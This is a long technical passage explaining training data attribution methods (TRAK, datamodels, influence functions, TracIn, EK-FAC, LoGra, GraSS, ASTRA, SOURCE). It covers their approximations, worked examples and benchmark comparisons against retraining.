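TRAK also scored higher in each row, so the ratios at equal accuracy would be larger. On QNLI, the ratio of times is much smaller than the ratio of model counts because computing and projecting BERT's gradients takes roughly six times as long as fine-tuning the model.

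But these datamodels are far from the best available. Each was a regression with more unknowns than measurements, fitted to 5,000 networks for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 30,000 networks for the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. The L1 penalty makes such a fit possible, but Ilyas and colleagues used 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, 60 times as many as in the table. Park and colleagues acknowledge that datamodels can outperform TRAK when given more computation.

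A datamodel fitted to 100,000 networks is probably considerably more accurate than TRAK. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' L1 regression, which used that many networks, had a correlation of roughly 0.67 with the expected output after a correction for seed noise. TRAK's LDS with 100 networks was 0.355, or about 0.46 after the same correction. The two groups used different networks and slightly different outputs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But TRAK achieves a useful part of the datamodel's accuracy with a thousandth as many networks.

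### Similar accuracy from different scores

Although TRAK predicts retraining about as well as a modest datamodel, the two methods mostly don't give similar scores to individual training examples. TRAK scores from 100 models have a rank correlation of only 0.26 with datamodel weights, among training examples with nonzero weights. The correlations for the other gradient methods are much lower, at 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn.

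One reason is that a rank correlation treats every example alike, while the prediction for a subset depends mostly on the few largest scores. For example, two methods might score ten training examples and both give the first a score of 10. The first method gives the others 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the second gives them the same scores in reverse order. The rank correlation between the methods' scores is −0.45. Yet across random halves of the data, their predictions have a correlation of 0.99, because nearly all the variation comes from whether the first example is included.

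In general, for random subsets of a fixed size, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two methods' predictions equals the Pearson correlation between their full lists of scores. Large scores dominate a Pearson correlation, and disagreement about the order of the many small ones barely affects it. The 0.26 figure also leaves out the examples that the datamodel gave no weight, so it doesn't measure whether TRAK correctly gives those examples low scores.

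A second reason is that two methods can be equally accurate without agreeing with each other. If two lists of scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For a datamodel at 0.67 and TRAK at 0.46, the same reasoning gives about 0.3. This is a different measure from the rank correlation of 0.26, so the close match may be a coincidence, but we should expect weak agreement between two estimates this noisy. The two methods do tend to succeed on the same queries. In CIFAR-2, TRAK's LDS is generally higher where the datamodel's is higher.

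In a theoretical study, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared TRAK with the true leave-one-out effects for models with fewer parameters than training examples. They found that linearisation and projection can each add errors large enough to reorder the examples considerably, while the Newton step adds little error. But if one example's true influence is much larger than another's, its TRAK score is also much larger. TRAK is therefore more reliable for separating strong from weak influences than for ordering the examples within either group.

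### How many models, and how fully trained

Most of TRAK's compute goes into its ensemble, so Park and colleagues looked for ways to build one with less, first by stopping training early. On CIFAR-10, where they normally trained for about 25 epochs, the LDS fell from 0.308 with fully trained networks to 0.100 with networks trained for a single epoch. One epoch is too few, but TRAK still scored higher with those networks than TracIn did with fully trained ones.

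The other saving was to take several checkpoints from each training run instead of one. Checkpoints from only 5 runs gave an LDS of 0.329, about 7% lower than the 0.355 from 100 separate runs. The best scores in the two experiments differ, so the numbers are comparable only within each experiment. The loss is surprisingly small if the ensemble is meant to average out the random seed, since checkpoints from one run share a seed. Some of the benefit of averaging must come from elsewhere, perhaps from reducing the error of each random projection.

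Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, extended this by making variants of a trained network. Their first method uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Each selection gives a slightly different network without further training. For TRAK, they found it was enough to compute the factor 1 − pᵢ with these variants and take the gradients from the original networks. The variants then need only a forward pass, which is much quicker than computing gradients.

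Deng and colleagues' second method makes the variants by fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the rest fixed. This takes some extra training, but the gradients are quicker to compute afterwards. Compared with independently trained ensembles of similar accuracy, the two methods cut training time by up to 80%, the time to compute scores by up to 60% and storage by up to 80%. They were tested on handwritten digits, CIFAR-2 and a transformer that generates piano music, always with 5,000 training examples, so the savings for large models are less certain.

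### Removing the examples that TRAK ranks highest

Park and colleagues also tested TRAK by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining.

One of these tests used CLIP, a model trained on batches of image-caption pairs to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. These are two classification problems, so TRAK can use the sum of their log-odds as the output. Park and colleagues trained CLIP on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and computed TRAK scores from 100 models. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 50 or 400 highest-scoring training examples, retrained ten models from scratch and measured how much the models' similarity score for the pair fell. They reported this drop in units of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity across the dataset.

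| Method for choosing removals | 50 removed | 400 removed |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Similarity according to CLIP | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| TracIn | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Removing the examples TRAK ranked highest did about three times as much damage as removing the most similar examples. Removing those TracIn ranked highest had very little effect, which suggests that losing 400 examples does little harm by itself. For one photograph with a caption about "a couple of animals" on grass, CLIP's nearest neighbours all showed giraffes. TRAK's top examples shared the phrase but did not always show giraffes, which makes sense if the model had to learn to connect that photograph with that wording.

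Park and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 test in which Ilyas and colleagues looked for the smallest set of removals that flips a prediction. TRAK scores from 100 networks worked about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks. TRAK did better here than in the LDS comparison, where it matched datamodels from only 5,000 networks. The flip test depends mainly on finding the strongest influences. Park and colleagues also plotted datamodels from 300,000 networks, but did not claim that TRAK matched those.

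TRAK can also replace datamodels in comparisons between training procedures. Earlier work with datamodels found that image classifiers trained on randomly cropped and flipped pictures rely on spider webs to recognise spiders. Park and colleagues recovered this finding from TRAK scores with about a hundredth of the computation.

The most surprising result was that TRAK did worse than BM25, a word-matching formula, at finding the training text that states a fact. The test used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of short abstracts labelled with the facts they state and queries that each ask for one fact. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a pretrained language model with 300 million parameters, on the abstracts. They selected the queries that the model could answer only after fine-tuning, then used each method to rank the abstracts for each query. On a measure where 1 means that an abstract stating the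 fact always comes first, BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

By the benchmark's standard, then, TRAK is much worse than a simple text search. But when Park and colleagues removed abstracts and fine-tuned again, TRAK's choices mattered most. Accuracy on the 50 queries they tested, averaged over eight models, fell by 34% without the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest. It fell by 10% without BM25's choices and by 12% without the abstracts labelled as stating the facts. (The paper's bar chart has 12% and 16.5% for these last two, and Park and colleagues also used 16.5% in their conference slides. The order is the same either way.)

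The model could usually still produce a fact after every abstract labelled as stating it was removed. It may have learned many of the facts in pretraining, with fine-tuning mainly teaching it how to answer this kind of query. In that case, the most important abstracts would be those that teach the format or strengthen useful associations, and a search for supporting text would miss them. The experiment can't confirm this, because it measured accuracy only on the targeted queries. If TRAK had picked abstracts that help with all kinds of queries, removing them would have lowered accuracy on other queries too, and the 34% would partly reflect a generally weaker model.

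## What gradient compression and curvature approximations lose

Influence functions, TRAK and EK-FAC all compute a score by multiplying three things: the query's gradient, an inverse curvature matrix and the training example's gradient. In symbols,

τᵢ = −∇φᵀ Ĥ⁻¹ gᵢ,

where Ĥ is the matrix that a method uses in place of the true Hessian. The full Hessian of a large network is too big to store, so a method must shorten the gradients, simplify the matrix or do both. TRAK shortens each gradient to a few thousand numbers and keeps a full curvature matrix for those. EK-FAC keeps the full gradients but forces the curvature matrix into a form that is easy to invert. The crudest option replaces the matrix with the identity, which leaves a plain inner product of two gradients.

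Two parameters are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The query's gradient is (10, 1), example A's is (10, 0) and example B's is (0, 5). Ignoring the sign, the scores are:

| Treatment of curvature | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 5 |
| Identity | 100 | 5 |
| Exact, with damping of 1 | 0.99 | 2.5 |
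| Exact, with damping of 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Exact, but without the second parameter | 1 | 0 |

B matters more than A because the loss is nearly flat along the second parameter, so B's gradient moves that parameter a long way. An estimate that ignores the curvature, damps it heavily or drops the flat direction wrongly ranks A above B.

### Where TRAK's errors come from

TRAK linearises the network's output, projects the gradients and applies a leave-one-out formula. Tong and colleagues worked out how much error each step adds. They compared two extreme cases: a related query, which is the training example itself, and an unrelated query, which is independent of the training set. For n training examples and a true parameter vector β of length ‖β‖, the sizes are as follows, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors:

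| Quantity | Related query | Unrelated query |
|---|---|---|
| True leave-one-out effect | ‖β‖²/n | ‖β‖/n |
| Error from linearisation | up to ‖β‖²/n | up to ‖β‖/n |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | up to ‖β‖²/n^1.5 | up to ‖β‖/n^1.5 |
| Factor by which projection shrinks the score | k/d | √(k/d) |

The linearisation error can be as large as the effect itself, and more data doesn't make it relatively smaller. The leave-one-out formula's error does become negligible as n grows. (Tong and colleagues analysed the full formula, including the leverage correction that TRAK leaves out in practice.)

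This explains why the estimates get exact rankings wrong but still identify strong influences. Two unrelated examples have effects of similar size, so an error of that size can easily swap their order. A related example's effect is about ‖β‖ times larger, so the error on an unrelated example is too small to rank it above the related one.

Random projection can close the gap between the scores of related and unrelated examples. If the curvature is the same in every direction, projecting the gradients of a model with d parameters onto a random k-dimensional subspace leaves each gradient with about √(k/d) of its original length. A related score multiplies a gradient by itself, so it falls to about k/d of its original size. The score for two unrelated gradients typically falls only to about √(k/d) of its original size, because projection also increases the cosine of the angle between them, typically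 from about 1/√d to about 1/√k.

Keeping 1% of the dimensions therefore shrinks related scores a hundredfold and unrelated ones tenfold. The related examples then stand out only if ‖β‖ is well above 10. In general, k must be much larger than d/‖β‖².

Apart from a common scale, random projection preserves the inner product of two gradients, but the theorem behind it only guarantees an error that is small compared with the product of their lengths. When the gradients are nearly perpendicular, that error can be much larger than the inner product itself.

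Tong and colleagues tested the theory on simulated three-class data with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of the related effects by the 95th percentile of the unrelated ones, so a value above 1 means the two groups barely overlap.

| Estimate | Weak related ÷ strong unrelated |
|---|---|
| True effect | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
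| Projected to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 | 0.42 |

Linearisation inflated all but the smallest effects by roughly 60–80% but hardly changed the separation, whereas projection to a quarter of the dimensions eliminated it.

They also ran a test on CIFAR-10 with a 1,800-parameter logistic regression. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images by true effect and by each estimate. With the linearised scores, the top-ranked image was correct for 74 test images, and adding the leave-one-out formula raised this to 75. Projection lowered it to 68 with 1,350 dimensions, 44 with 900 and 26 with 450. With 450 dimensions, 59% of the images in the estimated top half were also in the true top half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

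Neither test involved a deep network, and the main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples. For larger models, Tong and colleagues sketch a version that penalizes large parameters, and projection shrinks scores by the same two factors there. If that carries over to a network with ten million parameters, projecting to TRAK's 20,000 dimensions would shrink related scores 500-fold and unrelated ones about 22-fold.

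Averaging over a TRAK ensemble helps because each model has its own random projection. If the scores of M models were averaged directly, the condition on k would become a condition on M × k. TRAK instead averages the two factors of its score separately, which leaves an error in the sizes of the scores that adding more models doesn't remove.

### More dimensions do not always help

In Tong and colleagues' experiments, keeping more dimensions was always better. But when Park and colleagues increased TRAK's projection dimension on real networks, the LDS rose at first and then fell, and the best dimension was higher when they averaged more models. They suggested that a small projection has a regularising effect that competes with its approximation error.

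The likely reason is that TRAK has to invert a k × k matrix estimated from n examples. As k approaches n, the matrix's smallest eigenvalues approach zero, and inverting it magnifies noise. Tong and colleagues avoided this problem by studying models with few parameters relative to the amount of data. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) encountered it in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* when they ran TRAK on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images. They tried eight values of k from 128 to 20,480, and 512 worked best.

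### Cheaper ways to compress a gradient

An ordinary random projection multiplies every entry of the gradient by k random numbers, which can take longer than computing the gradient. LoGra, which Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, avoids most of this work by using the structure of a layer's gradient. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights contains every product of an entry of the layer's input a and an entry of the gradient δ at its output. This arrangement is called a Kronecker product and written a ⊗ δ. LoGra projects the two short vectors first and multiplies them afterwards:

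(P₁ ⊗ P₂)(a ⊗ δ) = (P₁a) ⊗ (P₂δ).

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Projecting its gradient directly to 4,096 numbers requires a matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra instead projects a and δ to 64 numbers each, which requires two matrices with about 262,000 entries each. It never builds the full gradient.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion tokens of text, Choe and colleagues report that gradient compression gives up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC. Much of this gain probably comes from storage, because compressed gradients are small enough to save once and reuse for every later query, while full gradients have to be recomputed.

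*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) goes further by discarding most of the gradient before projecting it. It keeps a random selection of the entries, called a random mask, then applies a sparse projection, which adds each remaining entry to just one of the k outputs with a random sign. The table gives the LDS for TRAK with 8,192 dimensions, with compression time in seconds in brackets.

| Compression | Small network, MNIST | ResNet-9, CIFAR-2 | Music transformer |
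|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask only | 0.432 (0.15) | 0.424 (0.13) | 0.147 (0.52) |
| Sparse projection only | 0.436 (0.48) | 0.475 (17.5) | 0.386 (21.3) |
| GraSS | not given | 0.455 (0.40) | 0.341 (2.7) |
| Fast structured projection | 0.435 (2.4) | 0.475 (81.9) | 0.401 (270) |

Sparse projection matches structured projection on the two image tasks and comes close on music, in a fraction of the time. GraSS is much faster still, but loses another 4% of the LDS on CIFAR-2 and 12% on music. Keeping only a random subset of the gradient entries works surprisingly well for images but fails for the music model, and Hu and colleagues have no theory for when it should work.

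For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, they used a variant called FactGraSS, which has LoGra's layer structure, and computed influence functions separately for each layer:

| Compression | 256 dimensions per layer | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.234 |
| FactGraSS | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.236 |
| Random mask only | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.239 |

The number of dimensions matters far more here than the compression method. Reducing the dimensions from 4,096 to 256 halves LoGra's score, while the three methods score almost the same at 4,096. FactGraSS took about 6 seconds to compress the gradients to 4,096 dimensions, and LoGra took 22.

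On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, FactGraSS compressed gradients 2.7 times as fast as LoGra, but the complete run, which included computing and saving the gradients, was only 18% faster. For a billion tokens, that is about 32 hours instead of 38 on one H200 chip. Nobody retrained a model of that size, so there is no LDS for these runs.

### From the Hessian to EK-FAC

EK-FAC reaches its curvature matrix through a series of simplifications, and each one assumes something about the network.

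**Gauss-Newton.** The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. The second comes from the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters, weighted by the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first term, as if the network were linear in its parameters. This removes negative eigenvalues, and it loses nothing once the network fits its training data perfectly, because that gradient is then zero.

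A block-diagonal matrix keeps the curvature within each layer and sets the interactions between layers to zero, so each layer's block can be inverted separately. This leaves out any effect that a change in one layer has on how far the others should move.

A network with two weights illustrates both steps. Let its output be w₁w₂, with both weights equal to 1, and let the loss be half the squared distance from a target. The diagonal entries of the curvature matrix are always 1, so only the entry linking the two layers differs:

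| Matrix | Link when the target is 4 | Link when the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | −2 | 1 |
| Gauss-Newton | 1 | 1 |
| Separate layers | 0 | 0 |

The Gauss-Newton estimate is exact when the target is 1, which the network fits perfectly, but has the wrong sign when the target is 4, which the network fits badly. Estimates that treat the layers separately are wrong for both targets.

**K-FAC.** A single layer's block can still be enormous, with 281 trillion entries for the layer with 16.8 million weights. Since each gradient is a ⊗ δ, the block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces this with the Kronecker product of the average of aaᵀ and the average of δδᵀ, each a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. This is exact if the size of a layer's input is unrelated to the size of the gradient at its output.

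A layer's inputs (a) and the gradients at its outputs (δ) are often related, but K-FAC treats them as independent. Suppose a layer has one weight, and half of the examples have a = 2 and δ = 2 while the rest have 0 for both. The true curvature is the average of a²δ², which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ² and gets 2 × 2 = 4. If instead half have a = 2 and δ = 0 and the rest have a = 0 and δ = 2, the true curvature is 0 and K-FAC still gives 4.

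**EK-FAC**, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the actual average squared gradient along each one. This fixes both one-weight examples. With many weights, however, the directions can be wrong, and EK-FAC can't rotate them. Convolutional layers need two further assumptions about how gradients at different positions in an image are related.

### Damping and the flat directions

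Damping shrinks the estimate most in flat directions. Choe and colleagues show that a damping of λ multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature σ by σ/(σ + λ). They use this to justify projection, arguing that a method can drop the flat directions that damping already suppresses. One version of LoGra therefore keeps only the directions that K-FAC ranks highest in curvature.

Wang and colleagues found that flat directions can matter a lot. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they used a small λ of 0.0001 and restricted the influence estimate to directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The LDS was much lower when they kept only the high-curvature directions. This is compatible with Choe and colleagues' result because, by their argument, every direction contributes about equally before damping, so dropping the flat ones is harmless only when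 λ is large enough to suppress them anyway.

Iterative solvers can add damping that the user didn't choose. Stopping a solver such as LiSSA after J steps of size α gives roughly the same result as an exact solver with extra damping of 1/(αJ). For example, a thousand steps of size 0.01 add damping of about 0.1, which can be much larger than the λ that the user set.

A well-chosen damping λ can also make the estimate more realistic. The influence formula assumes that training has converged in every direction, but K steps of size η can move the parameters by only about ηK times the gradient along a nearly flat direction. Setting λ to 1/(ηK) imposes the same limit on the estimate. Wang and colleagues chose λ this way in their main comparisons, with values from 0.0009 to 0.1.

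### Tests of better curvature

A more accurate Hessian does not necessarily give more accurate predictions of retraining, because the influence formula also relies on other assumptions. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. For every setting, they retrained about 5,000 times, using 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data.

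LDS was higher when the curvature was more accurate. The exact Hessian scored highest, closely followed by Gauss-Newton, then Gauss-Newton with each layer treated separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC.

| Network | Gauss-Newton | Separate layers | K-FAC's directions | K-FAC's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
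| Depth 8, 10 epochs | 72% | 13% | −2% | 18% |
| Depth 8, 100 epochs | 19% | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| Depth 8, 1,000 epochs | 5% | 47% | 9% | 39% |
| Depth 4, 100 epochs | 40% | 25% | 12% | 24% |
| Depth 1, 100 epochs | 12% | 9% | 34% | 46% |
| Depth 1, 32 units wide | 12% | 47% | 10% | 31% |
| Depth 1, 64 units wide | 19% | 25% | 21% | 35% |
| Depth 1, 128 units wide | 14% | 43% | 10% | 32% |

(The first five networks are 16 units wide, and the last three trained for 100 epochs.)

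As the two-weight example suggests, the Gauss-Newton approximation accounts for much of the fall early in training and almost none of it at the end. The other shares vary without a clear pattern. The methods differed little near convergence, so 47% of the fall at 1,000 epochs may not be a large amount.

Averaged over the eight networks in Hong and colleagues' study, K-FAC's scaling causes 53% of the error in the curvature matrix but only 31% of the fall in LDS, about the same as separating the layers (29%). The step that distorts the matrix most is therefore not necessarily the one that reduces attribution quality most. Hong and colleagues conclude that the scaling accounts for most of both losses, but their results support this only for the curvature error.

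Wang and colleagues tested larger networks, where nobody can compute the exact Hessian. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and corrects it step by step. It looks for the vector t that solves (G + λI)t = ∇φ, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix with all its interactions between layers. Each step measures how far t is from solving the equation on a small batch of data, then uses EK-FAC's matrix P to turn that into a correction:

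t ← t − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)t − ∇φ].

Suppose a model has one parameter, a true curvature of 8 and a query gradient of 8, with no damping. The correct value of t, the gradient divided by the curvature, is 1, but an EK-FAC curvature estimate of 4 gives t = 2. Starting from 2 with a step size of α = 0.25, ASTRA's next values are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. ASTRA divides each update by the EK-FAC estimate P, which speeds up convergence in flat directions, where solvers such as LiSSA are slow. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, but each new query needs its own run.

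The comparison used 100 random halves of each dataset, 100 queries and 10 to 100 retrainings per half. ASTRA beat EK-FAC with the same damping in almost every setting, which included regression, small image networks and GPT-2. A single model typically scored around 0.5, and averaging over several models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where an ASTRA ensemble scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. Some of that difference may come from the ensemble, but EK-FAC also makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers. Averaging helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, presumably because every model in an EK-FAC ensemble has the same kind of curvature error.

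### Which approximation costs the most

Heavy compression and poor curvature approximations can each halve the LDS. Cutting LoGra from 4,096 to 256 dimensions per layer halved it on GPT-2, and using EK-FAC instead of ASTRA halved it on the convolutional network, ignoring the effect of the ensemble. The loss from compression is easier to avoid, because doing so takes only more storage and computation. Among the curvature approximations, K-FAC's two-step factorisation distorts the matrix most, but EK-FAC already corrects the scaling. For a well-trained deep network, the largest remaining loss probably comes from treating the layers as separate, though the direct evidence is from tiny networks.

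Not every study finds that a better curvature approximation helps. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that carry a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence scores could find those sentences. They left out EK-FAC's correction to K-FAC because, in their experience, it "does not clearly improve attribution". But they compressed the gradients first, and they tested whether the methods found relevant sentences, not whether they predicted the outputs of retrained models.

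Bae and colleagues' breakdown is harder to reconcile with ASTRA's gains. They found that solver error was a small part of the gap between influence functions and retraining, which suggests that a better solver should barely help. But they removed one example at a time and compared the outputs of individual models, so their gap includes everything that changes when a network ends up at a different minimum. The LDS averages over seeds and compares only the ranking of subsets. This cancels much of that difference, so errors in the scores make up more of what remains.

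Better curvature approximations still leave a sizeable gap between the estimates and actual retraining. If the networks in the CIFAR-10 test were as noisy as those that Vary and colleagues measured, a perfect method would score about 0.97 with 50 retrainings per subset, so seed noise in the retrained models would explain little of why ASTRA scores only 0.6. ASTRA solves the influence equation almost exactly, so most of the remaining error must come from the equation itself, which uses gradients and curvature from the end of training and ignores the path the model took during training.

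## Differentiating through the whole training run

The influence formula uses only the final parameters, so it can't account for when an example appeared in training, how the step size changed or when training stopped. These details don't matter for a model that has converged to a single best solution, because it would have reached the same parameters regardless. But neural network training usually stops before that point, so these details affect how much each example influences the final model.

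This gets worse when developers train a model in stages, as they often do, first on one dataset and then on another. Bae, Lin and colleagues point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) that influence functions can't separate the two stages. The formula, when applied to the combined data, assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, although the model may have partly forgotten the first one.

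The alternative is unrolling, which treats the training run as one long calculation and differentiates through every step.

### Two steps by hand

Take a model with one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and let the loss on each training number be half its squared distance from θ. The step size is 0.5. The first step uses example A, the number 2, and the second uses example B, the number 6. With data weights, the run is

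θ₁ = θ₀ − 0.5·w_A·(θ₀ − 2)

θ₂ = θ₁ − 0.5·w_B·(θ₁ − 6).

At full weight, θ₁ is 1 and the final value, θ₂, is 3.5. Raising w_A increases θ₁ at a rate of 1. A higher θ₁ is closer to 6, so the second step raises it less, and only half of the increase remains in θ₂. The slope of θ₂ with respect to w_A is therefore 0.5. No step follows B, so the slope with respect to w_B is the full 2.5.

| Order | Final θ | Slope for A | Slope for B | Influence function for A |
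|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 | −0.75 |
| B, then A | 2.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.25 |

With many more small steps, θ would settle near 4, and A would pull it down from there in either order. The influence formula assumes that θ has already settled, so it gives A a negative effect in both rows. This is wrong in the first row, where A helped move θ up from 0. Without A, that run would end at 3 instead of 3.5.

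With many parameters, each later step multiplies an earlier change by the matrix I − ηH, where η is the step size and H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. If each batch holds one example, an example with gradient gₖ at step k changes the final parameters of a T-step run at the rate

−ηₖ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{k+1}H_{k+1}) gₖ.

An example that appears in several steps has one such term for each, and the terms add up.

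Each later training step multiplies an example's effect by 1 − ησ in a direction with curvature σ, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, fifty steps leave about 0.5% of the effect where the curvature is 1, but 95% where it is 0.01. The influence of early examples therefore remains mainly in directions with low curvature.

Computing this exactly requires storing the parameters from every training step, which takes a lot of storage space. In 2024, Bae and colleagues wrote that they knew of no exact unrolling on a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

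### TracIn: credit without the later steps

TracIn avoids the chain of matrices by leaving it out. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, wanted to know how much the query's loss fell at the steps that used a given example. Each of those steps moves the parameters by −η times the example's gradient, so the fall is approximately

η · (gradient of the query's loss)ᵀ (gradient of the example's loss),

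with both gradients taken at that step's parameters. The score is the sum over the steps that used the example. Added over all examples, the scores roughly equal the total fall in the query's loss during training.

In the two-step run, with θ itself as the output, TracIn attributes 1 to A and 2.5 to B, which add up to the total change of 3.5. But removing A lowers the final θ by only 0.5, because the second step makes up half of the difference, an effect TracIn does not account for.

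The straight-line approximation within each step is probably a much smaller problem. On a small MNIST network, Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual loss changes at individual steps for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

Replaying every training step for each new query is impractical, so the usual version evaluates the gradients at a few saved checkpoints. It assumes that every example appeared once between consecutive checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this may make the estimates less accurate, and the choice of checkpoints matters. On MNIST, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened.

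The checkpoint version also has the advantage of giving two identical training examples the same score. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the step-by-step method almost always gives them different scores because they appear at different times.

Garima and colleagues did not design TracIn to predict retraining. They argue that leave-one-out effects are the wrong target when a dataset contains near-duplicates, which can mask each other's effects. They mainly tested whether TracIn could find wrong labels. After they mislabeled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, while the top fifth of the influence-function ranking contained less than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer.

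TracIn agrees less well with retraining. On a small FashionMNIST network with half of the data removed, Bae and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.20 for TracIn and 0.08 for TRAK, with one trained model each. With ten models, TracIn reached 0.21 and TRAK 0.26. Averaging over more models barely improves TracIn's score, perhaps because most of its error comes from leaving out the later training steps and is similar in every model.

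In-Run Data Shapley, introduced in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, has a similar target. For each step, it considers how the query's loss would have changed if the step had used only some of the examples in its batch, and uses the Shapley value to divide the change among the examples. To first order, this gives TracIn's step-by-step score. A second-order version also makes similar examples in a batch share credit. Each step starts from the parameters that the full run reached, so the method doesn't account for how removing an example from one step would affect later steps. The scores therefore measure contributions to the original run rather than the result of retraining without the data.

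These estimates can still help to choose training data. In a GPT-2 experiment, about 16% of the text had negative second-order scores, and retraining without that text reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

### SOURCE: approximating the run in segments

SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues, keeps the later steps but divides the run into a few segments and approximates each one as a whole. It assumes that the curvature, the step size and each example's gradient have constant averages within a segment, and that the random variation at different steps is independent. These assumptions reduce the long product of matrices to a short formula.

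For a segment of K steps with step size η, average Hessian H and average gradient g for the example, define

r = (I − e^(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g and S = e^(−ηKH).

The exponential of a matrix applies the ordinary exponential to the curvature in each direction. Divided by the number of training examples n, r is the estimated change in the parameters from leaving the example out of that segment. S is the share of any earlier change that survives the segment. With three segments, the estimated effect of a removal on the final parameters is

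(r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁) / n.

The following values are for a segment of 100 steps with a step size of 0.1:

| Curvature | Multiplier in an undamped influence function | Multiplier in SOURCE | Share surviving a later segment of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 90% |

SOURCE agrees with the influence function in steep directions, but in flat ones it limits the movement to what 100 steps could produce. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with a damping of 1/(ηK), the value Wang and colleagues later used in their comparisons.

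The formula estimates an average over random batch orders, so it doesn't require knowing when each example appeared. When training has two stages, the effect of a first-stage example is S₂r₁/n₁, where n₁ is the size of the first dataset. Bae and colleagues approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC and average it over saved checkpoints. They mostly use six checkpoints in three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions.

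Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on tasks ranging from small regressions to fine-tuning GPT-2, with 100 random subsets per task and 5 to 100 retrainings on each. With half of the data removed and one trained model per method, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn. With ten models, it was still highest on every task except CIFAR-10. In Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison, SOURCE scored 0.39 and EK-FAC 0.26. All the methods scored much lower when Bae and colleagues removed only one example at a time, which is consistent with those effects being small relative to seed noise.

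Two further tests used conditions that the influence formula doesn't allow for. In the first, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values and trained for only three epochs. Influence functions, which had beaten TracIn on fully trained networks, now did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In the second, they trained networks in two stages and predicted the effect of removing first-stage data. One network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then digits rotated by 30 degrees. In these two tests, SOURCE using one model usually outscored the other methods using ten.

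SOURCE was also better at identifying helpful training examples in a test by Bae and colleagues. They took 100 test examples that five trained networks all classified correctly, removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful, and retrained with three seeds. Removing SOURCE's choices caused more misclassifications than removing those of the other methods on all four datasets, including CIFAR-10.

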